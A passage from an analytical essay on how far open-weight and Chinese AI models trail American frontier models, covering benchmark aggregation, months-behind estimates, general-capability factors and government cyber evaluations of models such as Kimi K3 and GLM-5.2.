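| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% | 3 |
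| | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 0 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind by an average of 35 points on three of the tests: CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges; PortBench, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language; and ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning. The gap on the other six tests averages 4 points, so the models would look nearly equal on those alone.

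Saturation explains much of this. Both models got almost everything right in mathematics, so the tests could not show how much better one of them might be. Including such tests in an average pulls the gap towards zero. The unweighted average across all nine tests is 87% for GPT-5.5 and 72% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a gap of 14 points before rounding. If CAISI had added six more mathematics contests with similar results, the gap would have fallen to about 9 points. If it had weighted the five domains equally, as it does in its IRT calculation, the gap would have been 20 points.

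A small gap between models doesn't always mean the test is saturated. GPT-5.5 missed about a fifth of the marks on FrontierScience, which uses olympiad problems and research-level questions, so it had room to pull further ahead. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on this test, 74% to 72%, and seems to be close to the leaders in answering science questions.

IRT reduces the effect of saturation. If two models both score 97% or more on a test, a wide range of abilities would fit their results almost equally well, so that test has little influence on the estimated gap. CAISI estimated scores of 1,260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with a margin of error of 28. On a chess-style scale, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten, the 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. CAISI's rounded figure, which triples the odds for every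 200 points, gives about 12.5 times.

GPT-5.5 has 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a task, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks in a category where DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half, a gap of 43 percentage points. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 97%, GPT-5.5 should solve 99.8%, a gap of less than 3 points.

On one mathematics contest GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so its odds there can't be calculated. On the other eight benchmarks, the ratio between the two models' overall odds is far below 14, reaching at most about 5 on the hacking challenges. One reason is that a benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty, including some that both models solve and some that neither can, which makes the ratio between the averages smaller than the ratio on a typical single task. Another is that the IRT model fits one gap to five domains in which the real gaps differ. The figure of 14 is a fair summary of the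 whole set of tests, but it is not a suitable estimate for hacking alone.

The benchmark score is more direct evidence of hacking ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32%, the same as GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's small, cheap models, and well below Claude Opus 4.6's 46%. But the 32% is less certain than the other scores, because CAISI ran only a subset of the challenges on DeepSeek V4 Pro and used the IRT model to estimate the overall result.

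### Whether to trust CAISI's figure

There are reasonable grounds to be suspicious of CAISI's estimate of the lag. CAISI belongs to the American government, which is competing with China and has an interest in finding that American companies are ahead. It built two of the three tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst. PortBench isn't public, so DeepSeek can't rerun it or check the marking for mistakes. Other methods also gave a much shorter lag. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb matched open-weight models with the earliest closed model to reach the same score on the Artificial Analysis index, and put DeepSeek V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind, the smallest gap in the series.

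CAISI's main answer is that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own result on GPQA-Diamond to make sure it was running the model properly. These are good precautions, but CAISI's staff could still have unintentionally chosen tests that suit American models. A team that has spent years working with American models might well build its tests around what those models do well.

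The results are evidence against a large bias of that kind. ARC-AGI-2 comes from an independent foundation, and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by 33 points on its restricted questions, almost as far as on CAISI's own PortBench. Separately, *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Artificial Analysis has no government role, and the gap between open and closed models on its index grew from 3 points to 12 when it moved most of the index to private tests. That change also made the tests harder, so privacy may not be the only cause.

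DeepSeek also had an interest, and it chose which results to publish after seeing them. CAISI's eight-month figure is probably the better estimate of how far behind the model is on unfamiliar work, though DeepSeek's two-month figure may still be about right for a customer whose work resembles the public benchmarks.

UK AISI's two explanations for the differing lags it reported could also apply here, and they have different implications for danger. If developers have tuned open models for public benchmarks, the models are weaker than their scores suggest at the skills those benchmarks are meant to measure, including any related harmful ones. If open models instead struggle with long tasks, how far they lag in danger depends on whether an attack requires such tasks. Breaking into a large network probably does, but looking up a fact about a pathogen does not.

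### Looking back and looking forward

A lag in months depends on several more choices than a gap in points does, although it seems easier to understand. Most published figures, including CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, are backward-looking. A forward-looking lag, the time the follower still needs to catch up, requires a forecast.

The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. Suppose the leader gains 20 points a year, the follower gains 10, and they are 10 points apart. The leader was at the follower's level six months ago, but the follower will need a year to reach the leader's current level. If the follower improves faster than the leader did, the forward-looking lag is shorter.

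The forward-looking lag is often more useful for questions about danger. A government worried about today's best hacking model wants to know how long it has before other countries or criminals have an equally good one. Using a backward-looking lag to estimate that time assumes that the follower will repeat the leader's progress at the same pace.

The lag calculated for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, depends heavily on the method. scaling01 calculated the model's backward-looking lag on two indexes, using two methods. The first finds the American models that score just above and just below Kimi K3 and counts back to their release dates. The second fits a smooth trend to each country's best models and measures the distance in time between the trends.

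| Index | Nearest American models | Trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The "months behind" estimates for one model on one day range from just over a month to six months. Most of the difference comes from the choice of index. Kimi K3 was strong in the kinds of work that the Artificial Analysis index then favoured, and Artificial Analysis reported that it came first on AutomationBench-AA. It was much weaker at difficult mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported a score of about 39% on the hardest tier.

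Kimi K3 did better on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, beating Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. According to scaling01, none of the 35 covered cyber, biology, chemistry or anything else relevant to safety. The results gave no direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, though they supported the view that Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in coding.

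The trend lines give higher figures because they smooth over a single good release. If Kimi K3 was unusually strong for its date, the trend would understate Moonshot's position. Counting back to the nearest model would overstate that position if K3 only looked strong because it came out just before the next American release. scaling01 preferred the trend but reported both.

### How precise the months are

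Epoch AI had not yet scored Kimi K3 when scaling01 wrote, so the figures for Epoch's index rest on an estimate. scaling01 first predicted a score of 158.3 from Kimi K3's result on the Artificial Analysis index, which usually agrees closely with Epoch's. A direct calculation from the available benchmarks then gave 155.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 153.9 to 158.2. The difference is within the margin of error, but a lower score is what one would expect if the Artificial Analysis index overstated Kimi K3's capabilities.

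That seemingly narrow interval corresponds to a wide range of lags in months. In Epoch AI's published scores, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 154.2 in December 2025, and GPT-5.5 reached 158.2 in April 2026. Kimi K3 was about seven months behind if its true score was at the bottom of scaling01's interval, and less than three months behind if it was at the top. This range leaves out the uncertainty in the American scores, whose own intervals are often more than 10 points wide. A lag of "5.3 months" is therefore better read as anywhere from about three months to most of a year.

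Epoch AI's averages are a little more stable because they cover several releases. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models since January 2026 had been four months behind the closed frontier, or 8 points on its index, compared with three months and about 7 points in an earlier estimate. Because the intervals are so wide, the change from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap was growing.

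Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, later measured the gap with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a new scale designed for comparing models over time. On this index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, a little over three months, when its weights became public. That is close to scaling01's trend estimate on the older Artificial Analysis index and well short of the five or six months on Epoch AI's. Raschka and scaling01 might be expected to agree because they both used Artificial Analysis scores, so the check does little to settle which index is right.

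Raschka's figures also show how much the measured lag depends on the date chosen. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out on 1 September 2026. Customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot from 23 October, 52 days behind. Its weights became public on 4 November, 64 days behind. By 3 December, with no better open-weight model available, the lag had grown to 93 days. All three numbers are correct, so a writer could choose one to make the gap look small or large.

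In some cases, the date the weights were released matters most for danger, because from then on anyone with enough computing power can run the model without Moonshot's supervision. The earlier date is more relevant to judging Moonshot's own abilities, though Moonshot had finished training even before then. Raschka notes that the American laboratories may also have reached these scores earlier in private.

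An open-weight lag also doesn't measure how far one country is behind another. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December, nearly three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro was when its own weights came out. Ergo's lag shows only that the American companies with the strongest models hadn't released their weights.

### Testing the forecasts

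scaling01 also made a forecast. The target was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026 and made available only to selected organisations. scaling01 put it at 161 on Epoch AI's index. At their recent rate of progress, the best Chinese models would reach that score around 7 March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview. Separate trends for the companies Moonshot and Z.ai gave late December 2026, or nearly 9 months, with a range of about 7 to 12.

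These figures count from the day Anthropic announced its model, so the time left for the Chinese companies to catch up was shorter. When scaling01 was writing in mid-July 2026, late December was about five months away and early March nearly eight. Someone who heard that China was "11 months behind" and counted from July would have expected the Chinese equivalent in June 2027, three months later than scaling01 did.

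By one measure, Moonshot has so far matched or beaten the forecast. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, two weeks before the earliest date in scaling01's 90% range for the company. On the Progress Index, the model scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 had put within a point of Mythos Preview. But the forecast was for Epoch AI's index, where Kimi K3 had looked weaker than on Artificial Analysis's, so Moonshot may not have reached the target there.

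Meanwhile, in November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, 13 points above the level that scaling01 had expected Chinese models to reach that winter. A government can use a forward-looking lag to estimate when other developers will match today's best model, but not when they will catch up with the leader, because that depends on how much the leader improves in the meantime.

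Forecasts of when the trailing models will catch up have varied as much as estimates of how far behind they are. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's trends showed Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, but the same method showed no crossing on Epoch AI's index. Using a similar chart of the Artificial Analysis index, Dborin had predicted in *Prediction* that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was three months behind on that day.

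## Whether one general ability explains all the scores

A composite index is a better guide to danger the more closely ordinary and harmful skills are correlated. There is good evidence that they are correlated across the whole range of models, but this is much less certain among the handful at the top.

### How closely benchmark scores agree

Epoch AI measured how similarly about 15 benchmarks rank models. It used rank correlations, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means neither ranking helps predict the other. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A mathematics test therefore predicts how models rank on a coding test almost as well as a second coding test would.

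Psychologists have known of a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that those who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. The general factor is the single statistical dimension that explains much of this shared variation. It typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

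One way to look for a general factor is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that this sum, called the first principal component, captured about half the variation in the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The weights were all positive and fairly similar, so the component behaves much like a plain average.

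Studies of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard give higher figures than Epoch AI's. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) covers twelve benchmarks and the 96 model configurations with results on all of them, counting each effort setting of a model separately. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and one factor explained 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Because both studies used the same leaderboard, they don't independently confirm each other. Epoch AI's figure may be lower because its tests were more varied, including watching videos and operating a computer, and because it had to estimate missing scores.

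Zhu also tested how well an overall score predicts results on benchmarks left out of it. For four benchmarks of professional work, the average score on the other eleven explained about 77% of the differences between models. We can therefore use a model's overall score to make a good guess about how it would do on an ordinary test it hasn't taken. Since direct tests of dangerous capabilities are slow and partly secret, this is a strong practical argument for relying on overall scores in the meantime.

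### Hazardous knowledge and general capability

The best-known evidence on harmful skills comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), who examined in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. They calculated a general capability score for 26 chat models from twelve ordinary benchmarks and compared it with results on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. The correlations were 0.88 for biology, 0.86 for cyber and 0.81 for chemistry. (The paper prints them as negative because it counts hazardous knowledge as a lower safety score.) The capability score had a correlation of only 0.62 with Arena ratings, so it predicted models' hazardous knowledge better than it predicted their popularity with voters.

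These models were small by today's standards and ranged from half a billion parameters for the weakest that Ren and colleagues list to well over a hundred billion for the strongest. A larger model trained on more text remembers more facts of every kind, including dangerous ones. That is enough to explain a high correlation on a test of facts, but remembering more facts is weaker evidence about whether the larger model could carry out an attack.

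More recent results are consistent with this. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested twelve commercial models from four families, released over 41 months, and found that knowledge of chemical and biological hazards rose over time within every family. But these increases don't show which family leads.

Strong models of similar age have very close scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists scores on WMDP's 408 chemistry questions of 78.2% for GLM-5.3, 77.5% for GLM-5.2 and 77% for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 differ by only five questions, and the typical chance error in each score is about two percentage points, or eight questions. The test can't establish the models' order, so even a perfect measure of general ability could not predict it.

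### Why the correlation weakens near the top

A correlation weakens when only cases close to one another are compared, an effect statisticians call range restriction. For example, taller adults tend to be better at basketball, but height is a much poorer guide to skill among professional players, nearly all of whom are tall.

The same thing can happen to AI models. Suppose hacking ability has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability across all models. This is a generous assumption, close to the highest figures in *Safetywashing* and equal to the median correlation between Epoch AI's index and the benchmarks that go into it. If both abilities are in standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance from the average), then

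hacking ability = 0.9 × general ability + everything else

"Everything else" includes whatever a developer did specifically for or against hacking. If the correlation is 0.9, the standard deviation of "everything else" must be √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44.

Now take a group of leading models whose spread in general ability is only a fifth as large. General ability now contributes a spread of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while everything else still contributes 0.44. If r is the correlation across all models and u is the leaders' spread as a fraction of the full spread, the correlation among the leaders is

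r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²) = 0.18 / √(0.19 + 0.0324) ≈ 0.38

The table gives the result for other spreads. The last column assumes that both abilities follow a bell curve.

| Spread in general ability, compared with all models | Correlation with hacking ability | Chance that the model with more general ability is the better hacker |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.90 | 86% |
| Half | 0.72 | 76% |
| A fifth | 0.38 | 62% |
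| A tenth | 0.20 | 56% |

If general ability explains a fifth of the spread in scores, picking the more generally capable model would be right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The figure of one fifth is only an illustration, and the formula assumes that everything else varies as much among the leaders as among all models. If the leading companies all train for the same skills, everything else varies less among their models and the correlation falls less, but it falls further if they specialise. Errors in the scores would also reduce it.

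Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have this problem. The models with METR time horizons, for example, range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank two models that far apart in the same order. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, this helps explain why time horizons and FrontierMath correlate highly with other tests even though current models differ on them.

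Rankings also agree less when researchers compare similar models. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) compares rankings based on an AI model's judgments of the answers with Arena's. When the comparison covered only pairs of models about 40 Arena points apart, agreement for one such method fell by 25 points, where 100 would be perfect agreement. A 40-point gap is about the size of the American lead over China on Arena in March 2026.

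Sometimes a correlation even changes sign. *BenchScope* (2026) compares open-weight models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. The correlation between the two scores was about +0.5 across a wide range of model sizes. Among models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, it was about −0.68, so models that scored higher on MATH tended to score lower on MuSR. Range restriction can shrink a correlation towards zero but can't reverse it, so there must have been another cause. Training for one skill may have made models worse at the other.

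There are too few leading models today to measure the correlation between general ability and hacking reliably among them. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, initially found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks on seven models. With 18 models it was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A chart of seven leading models could therefore appear to show, by chance alone, that general ability and hacking go together or that they conflict.

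### Whether the general factor is only the passage of time

Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. This alone would make benchmark scores correlate, even if the underlying skills were unrelated. Researchers can correct for this by predicting each model's score from its release date and studying only the difference between the actual and predicted scores.

Krakauer did this for 19 models and five benchmarks, and the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's larger dataset, the main factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the size of that fall is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall). A large general factor remains in both studies. Models that do well for their date on one benchmark tend to do well for their date on others, which is evidence in favour of overall scores.

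However, models released on the same date can differ widely in ability. Companies often release a large flagship and a small, cheap model together, and the flagship wins on most tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor among open models largely reflects their size. Zhu reports that when Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Rival flagships are close in both release date and size, so they differ little in much of what produces the general factor.

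Krakauer also looked at separate periods, using four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of variation in the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets this as growing specialisation after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. That may be right, but four models are far too few to establish it. The earliest period included both GPT-4 and the much weaker Llama 2, so its high figure doesn't show that close rivals once had nearly identical profiles.

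### "Claudiness"

After Epoch AI removed the general component from its data, the largest remaining pattern was a second component. Models scored high on it if they did well at agentic work, such as doing jobs in a simulated company or operating a computer, but poorly at understanding videos and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A colleague of the analyst immediately recognised the profile, saying "it's Claude", and Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The five highest-scoring models on it were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

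The five models lowest in Claudiness included both GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are far apart in general capability. Claudiness therefore seems to reflect a developer's priorities more than how advanced its models are. Epoch AI thinks it matches Anthropic's public focus on agentic coding.

The evidence for this component is weak. When Epoch AI compared it with components from random data of the same shape, it was only borderline statistically significant. But a component that is minor across all models can still matter a lot when comparing the leading ones. If two flagship models have almost the same general score, most of the difference between them lies in patterns like this one.

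### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two ways a general factor could arise. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer that raises it improves everything at once. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate and each needs its own training, but the large developers work on them all because customers want many of them.

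A rich school may win prizes for both swimming and music because it pays for good teachers in both. If it dismissed the swimming coach, its success in music wouldn't help its swimmers. You can't tell from the prizes alone whether the school has unusually gifted pupils or just a large budget. Similarly, benchmark scores would correlate whether they reflected one general ability or developers' investment in many separate ones. Krakauer makes a related distinction between a general factor that merely summarises test results and one that causes them.

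In a deep world, hacking and biological skills would improve along with everything else, whether or not the developer wanted them to. Leaving hacking exercises or virology papers out of training would make little difference to those skills. If two developers' models were equally capable overall, the models would also be about equally dangerous, apart from differences in safeguards.

If a model's skills depend mostly on what its developer chooses to train, a developer could leave out a dangerous domain and keep nearly all of its overall score, since the indexes hardly test such domains. Its rank would then overstate the danger. A developer with a mediocre rank could also train a model that is very good at hacking, and its rank would understate the danger. Dangerous skills would probably vary more between developers than ordinary ones, because every large developer has customers who want better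 code, but few legitimate customers want help with pathogens.

Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. It suggests that heavy spending on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, might be stronger evidence. A developer would have less reason to buy this data if one general ability carried over to every industry. But Epoch AI allows that such training may improve other skills too.

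Claude Mythos Preview is evidence for a single general ability. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic didn't train the model on security tasks, and its hacking skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Still, its lead varied by area. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put it about 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). On the general index, scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview was only about 3 points above GPT-5.5's score, which is less than two months of progress at the recent rate. The intervals are too wide to be sure that its lead was larger in cyber, but the general scores were a poor guide to whether it was.

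The truth is probably somewhere between the two worlds, with training in one skill mostly helping similar skills. Writing an exploit is close to ordinary programming, so a good coding model will probably be fairly good at hacking even if its developer removes cyberattack material from training, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Practical virology has less in common with the work most customers pay for, so leaving it out of training may remove more of the skill. If so, the strong correlation for biology in *Safetywashing* would no longer hold once some developers filtered their training data and others didn't.

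### One number or several

If models have several separate abilities, a set of scores should describe them better than a single score. Zhu notes that earlier studies found between one and eight such abilities, or factors, depending partly on the statistical rule for counting them. Zhu's data supported only one factor under the rule fixed in advance. But three factors predicted the hidden scores on professional work slightly better than the simple average did, explaining 81% of the differences instead of 77%, though this advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. A single index therefore seems to lose a small amount of real information on ordinary benchmarks.

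The *ADELE technical blog* objects that such studies use too narrow a range of tests. It also argues that the belief that models have only one to three underlying abilities is inconsistent with the belief that they are "jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and poor at similar ones. It proposes defining a set of abilities in advance instead of extracting them from the scores.

The complaint about narrow tests matters for dangerous capabilities because factor analysis can't detect an ability that hardly any of the questions measure. A separate talent for hacking or working with pathogens could exist without showing up in an analysis of common benchmarks. The charge of inconsistency is less convincing, because a factor that explains three quarters of the variation still leaves a quarter for jaggedness, and that quarter may account for most of the difference between models with similar overall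 scores.

A single score summarises what models can do much better than it summarises how safely they behave. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variation and fitted the data poorly. They needed three factors, which together explained 77%: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated.

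### Comparing generations and comparing rivals

Overall scores are better evidence of which model is more dangerous when the gap between them is large. Suppose, as before, that general ability and hacking ability have a correlation of 0.9. If two models are two standard deviations apart in general ability, the expected difference in hacking ability is 1.8 standard deviations. Other factors could still favour the weaker model, but the typical difference they produce is only 0.44 × √2, or about 0.62, so the model with the higher overall score would be the better hacker more than 99% of the time. If the models are only a fifth of a standard deviation apart, the expected difference is 0.18, and the higher-scoring model would be the better hacker about 61% of the time.

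This calculation also assumes that we know which model has more general ability, but near the top we often don't. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) estimates three abilities from benchmark answers and, for each ability, gives a range of plausible ranks for each of the five highest-scoring models. Every range included first place, and many spanned dozens or even hundreds of places.

The size of a gap in general ability is an even weaker guide to the size of a gap in danger. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a test score is two steps away from what people care about, because the score must first be related to the ability it measures, and that ability to its real importance. Each step may stretch one part of the scale and compress another. A claim about which model is better can hold despite some of this distortion, but a claim that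 one model is twice as far ahead as another usually can't.

An overall score is therefore good evidence that a leading model from 2026 has greater dangerous capability than one from 2023, or that a flagship has more than a small model released alongside it. A developer that is a full generation behind overall is very probably behind in hacking too, unless it trained specifically for hacking. A lead of a few points between rival flagships released in the same month is only slight evidence of which is better at hacking, and one good direct test could easily outweigh it.

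## Where cyber tests agree and disagree with the overall rankings

Hacking is probably the easiest dangerous capability to test directly, because a program can check whether an attack worked. In summer 2026, government tests of hacking ability put three leading open-weight models in the same order as the Artificial Analysis index did. But in the same tests, the best American models were far ahead of the best Chinese one, even though they led it by only a few points on the index.

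### What the tests measure and what they lack

Narrow cyber tasks test one skill at a time. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave each model five attempts at each of 70 such tasks, across four levels of difficulty. The 18 easiest suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, while the 8 hardest require ten or more years of experience. A model that can do many of these tasks may still be unable to combine the skills into an attack.

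ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how far a model can exploit known software flaws. It covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes 16 checkpoints, from crashing the program to full code execution, where the attacker can make the target run anything. The score is the percentage of checkpoints the model reaches across all 41 flaws, so a model can score fairly well without ever taking control of a target. ExploitBench covers only one program and doesn't test whether the model can find flaws by itself.

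"The Last Ones", the 32-step cyber range, tests whether a model that starts with access to the network can carry out a whole attack. Each run has a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Testers usually report the average number of steps a model completes, although the steps may not be equally hard.

The range is easier than most real networks. UK AISI and CAISI point out that it has no active defenders or defensive software, that a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, and that its designers built in a route to the goal. A model that completes the range can probably attack a small, badly defended company, but the range provides almost no evidence about whether the model could stay unnoticed in a bank's network for a week.

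Some people in the industry think all these tests are too basic. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios for its article *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that they measure only the fundamentals and are a long way from showing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Slater has a reason to say this, since Armadin sells more realistic testing, but the tests' lack of defenders is a real limitation.

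### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that in early votes on Arena, developers preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see). In Arena's text ranking, Kimi K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and beat the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8. The next day Artificial Analysis ranked it third, with 57 points, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

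A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published the results of their joint cyber tests. The leaders' ExploitBench average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

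Kimi K3 achieved full code execution in none of the 41 tasks, while the leaders achieved it in nearly 50%. Bad luck can't explain that gap. A model with a true success rate of 7% would fail all 41 tasks about one time in twenty, so Kimi K3's true rate in this test was probably below 7%.

On the range, Kimi K3 was capable but unreliable. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and since its average was step 17, the other nine must have ended at about step 15 on average. The strongest American models completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts. A model with a 60% chance of success would have only about a 1 in 600 chance of completing it at most once in ten attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain this gap either.

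UK AISI and CAISI called their assessment preliminary. Kimi K3's weights weren't public yet, and the institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability uses only ExploitBench, so it has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. They also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

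Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills and works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, later ran its own copy of Kimi K3. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on narrow tasks. Kimi K3 was also the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, something no publicly tested model could do at the end of 2025. On the hardest tests, which involve finding new flaws in real software, it made some progress but solved none of them. These results fit the government's well. Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model at hacking at the time, but it was still clearly worse than the leading closed models.

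### Kimi K3 and its neighbours on the index

It's tempting to conclude that Kimi K3 was a strong general model that was strangely bad at hacking. But the leaders in the government tests were the strongest hackers available, and Kimi K3's neighbours on the Artificial Analysis index weren't very good at ExploitBench either. CAISI had tested two of them a few weeks earlier:

| Model | Artificial Analysis index, summer 2026 | ExploitBench |
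|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 41% |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | 24% |

The ExploitBench scores come from two runs. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the earlier run and 24% in the later one. If Claude Opus 4.8 would also have scored 3 points higher under the later conditions, Kimi K3 was about 9 points behind it. Kimi K3 was 44 points behind the leaders.

Claude Opus 4.8, an American model, has almost the same index score as Kimi K3 and is about four-fifths as far behind the leaders on cyber tests. Yet Claude Fable 5, the top model on the index in June, was only 4 points ahead of Opus 4.8. Using the index to compare Opus 4.8 with the American models best at hacking would therefore have been much the same mistake as using it to compare China with the United States.

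The table is also a small example of range restriction. GLM-5.2 is several points behind the other three models on the index and also comes last on ExploitBench. Those three are within two points of one another on the index, and their order on ExploitBench is exactly reversed. Three models would be exactly reversed by chance one time in six, so this doesn't show that better general models are worse at hacking, but it does show that a two-point lead on the index is a poor guide to which model is better at it.

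Kimi K3 still did somewhat worse than expected from its index score, and CAISI had seen the same thing in earlier Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek V3.1 trailed American models on almost every benchmark, and by the most in software engineering and cyber. CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking trailed even older American models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on cyber and software tasks that require a model to act on its own.

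### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, seems to be an exception to this pattern. CAISI rated its overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cyber, CAISI rated it on par with Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of about four months. The overall lag would have made GLM-5.2 look slightly less dangerous than it was.

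The two-month difference is small, and CAISI's estimates of both abilities have margins of error, so it may not mean much. UK AISI's results also show that the cyber lag depends on the kind of test. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. On "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. So the cyber lag was shorter than the overall lag on the narrow tasks and longer on "The Last Ones".

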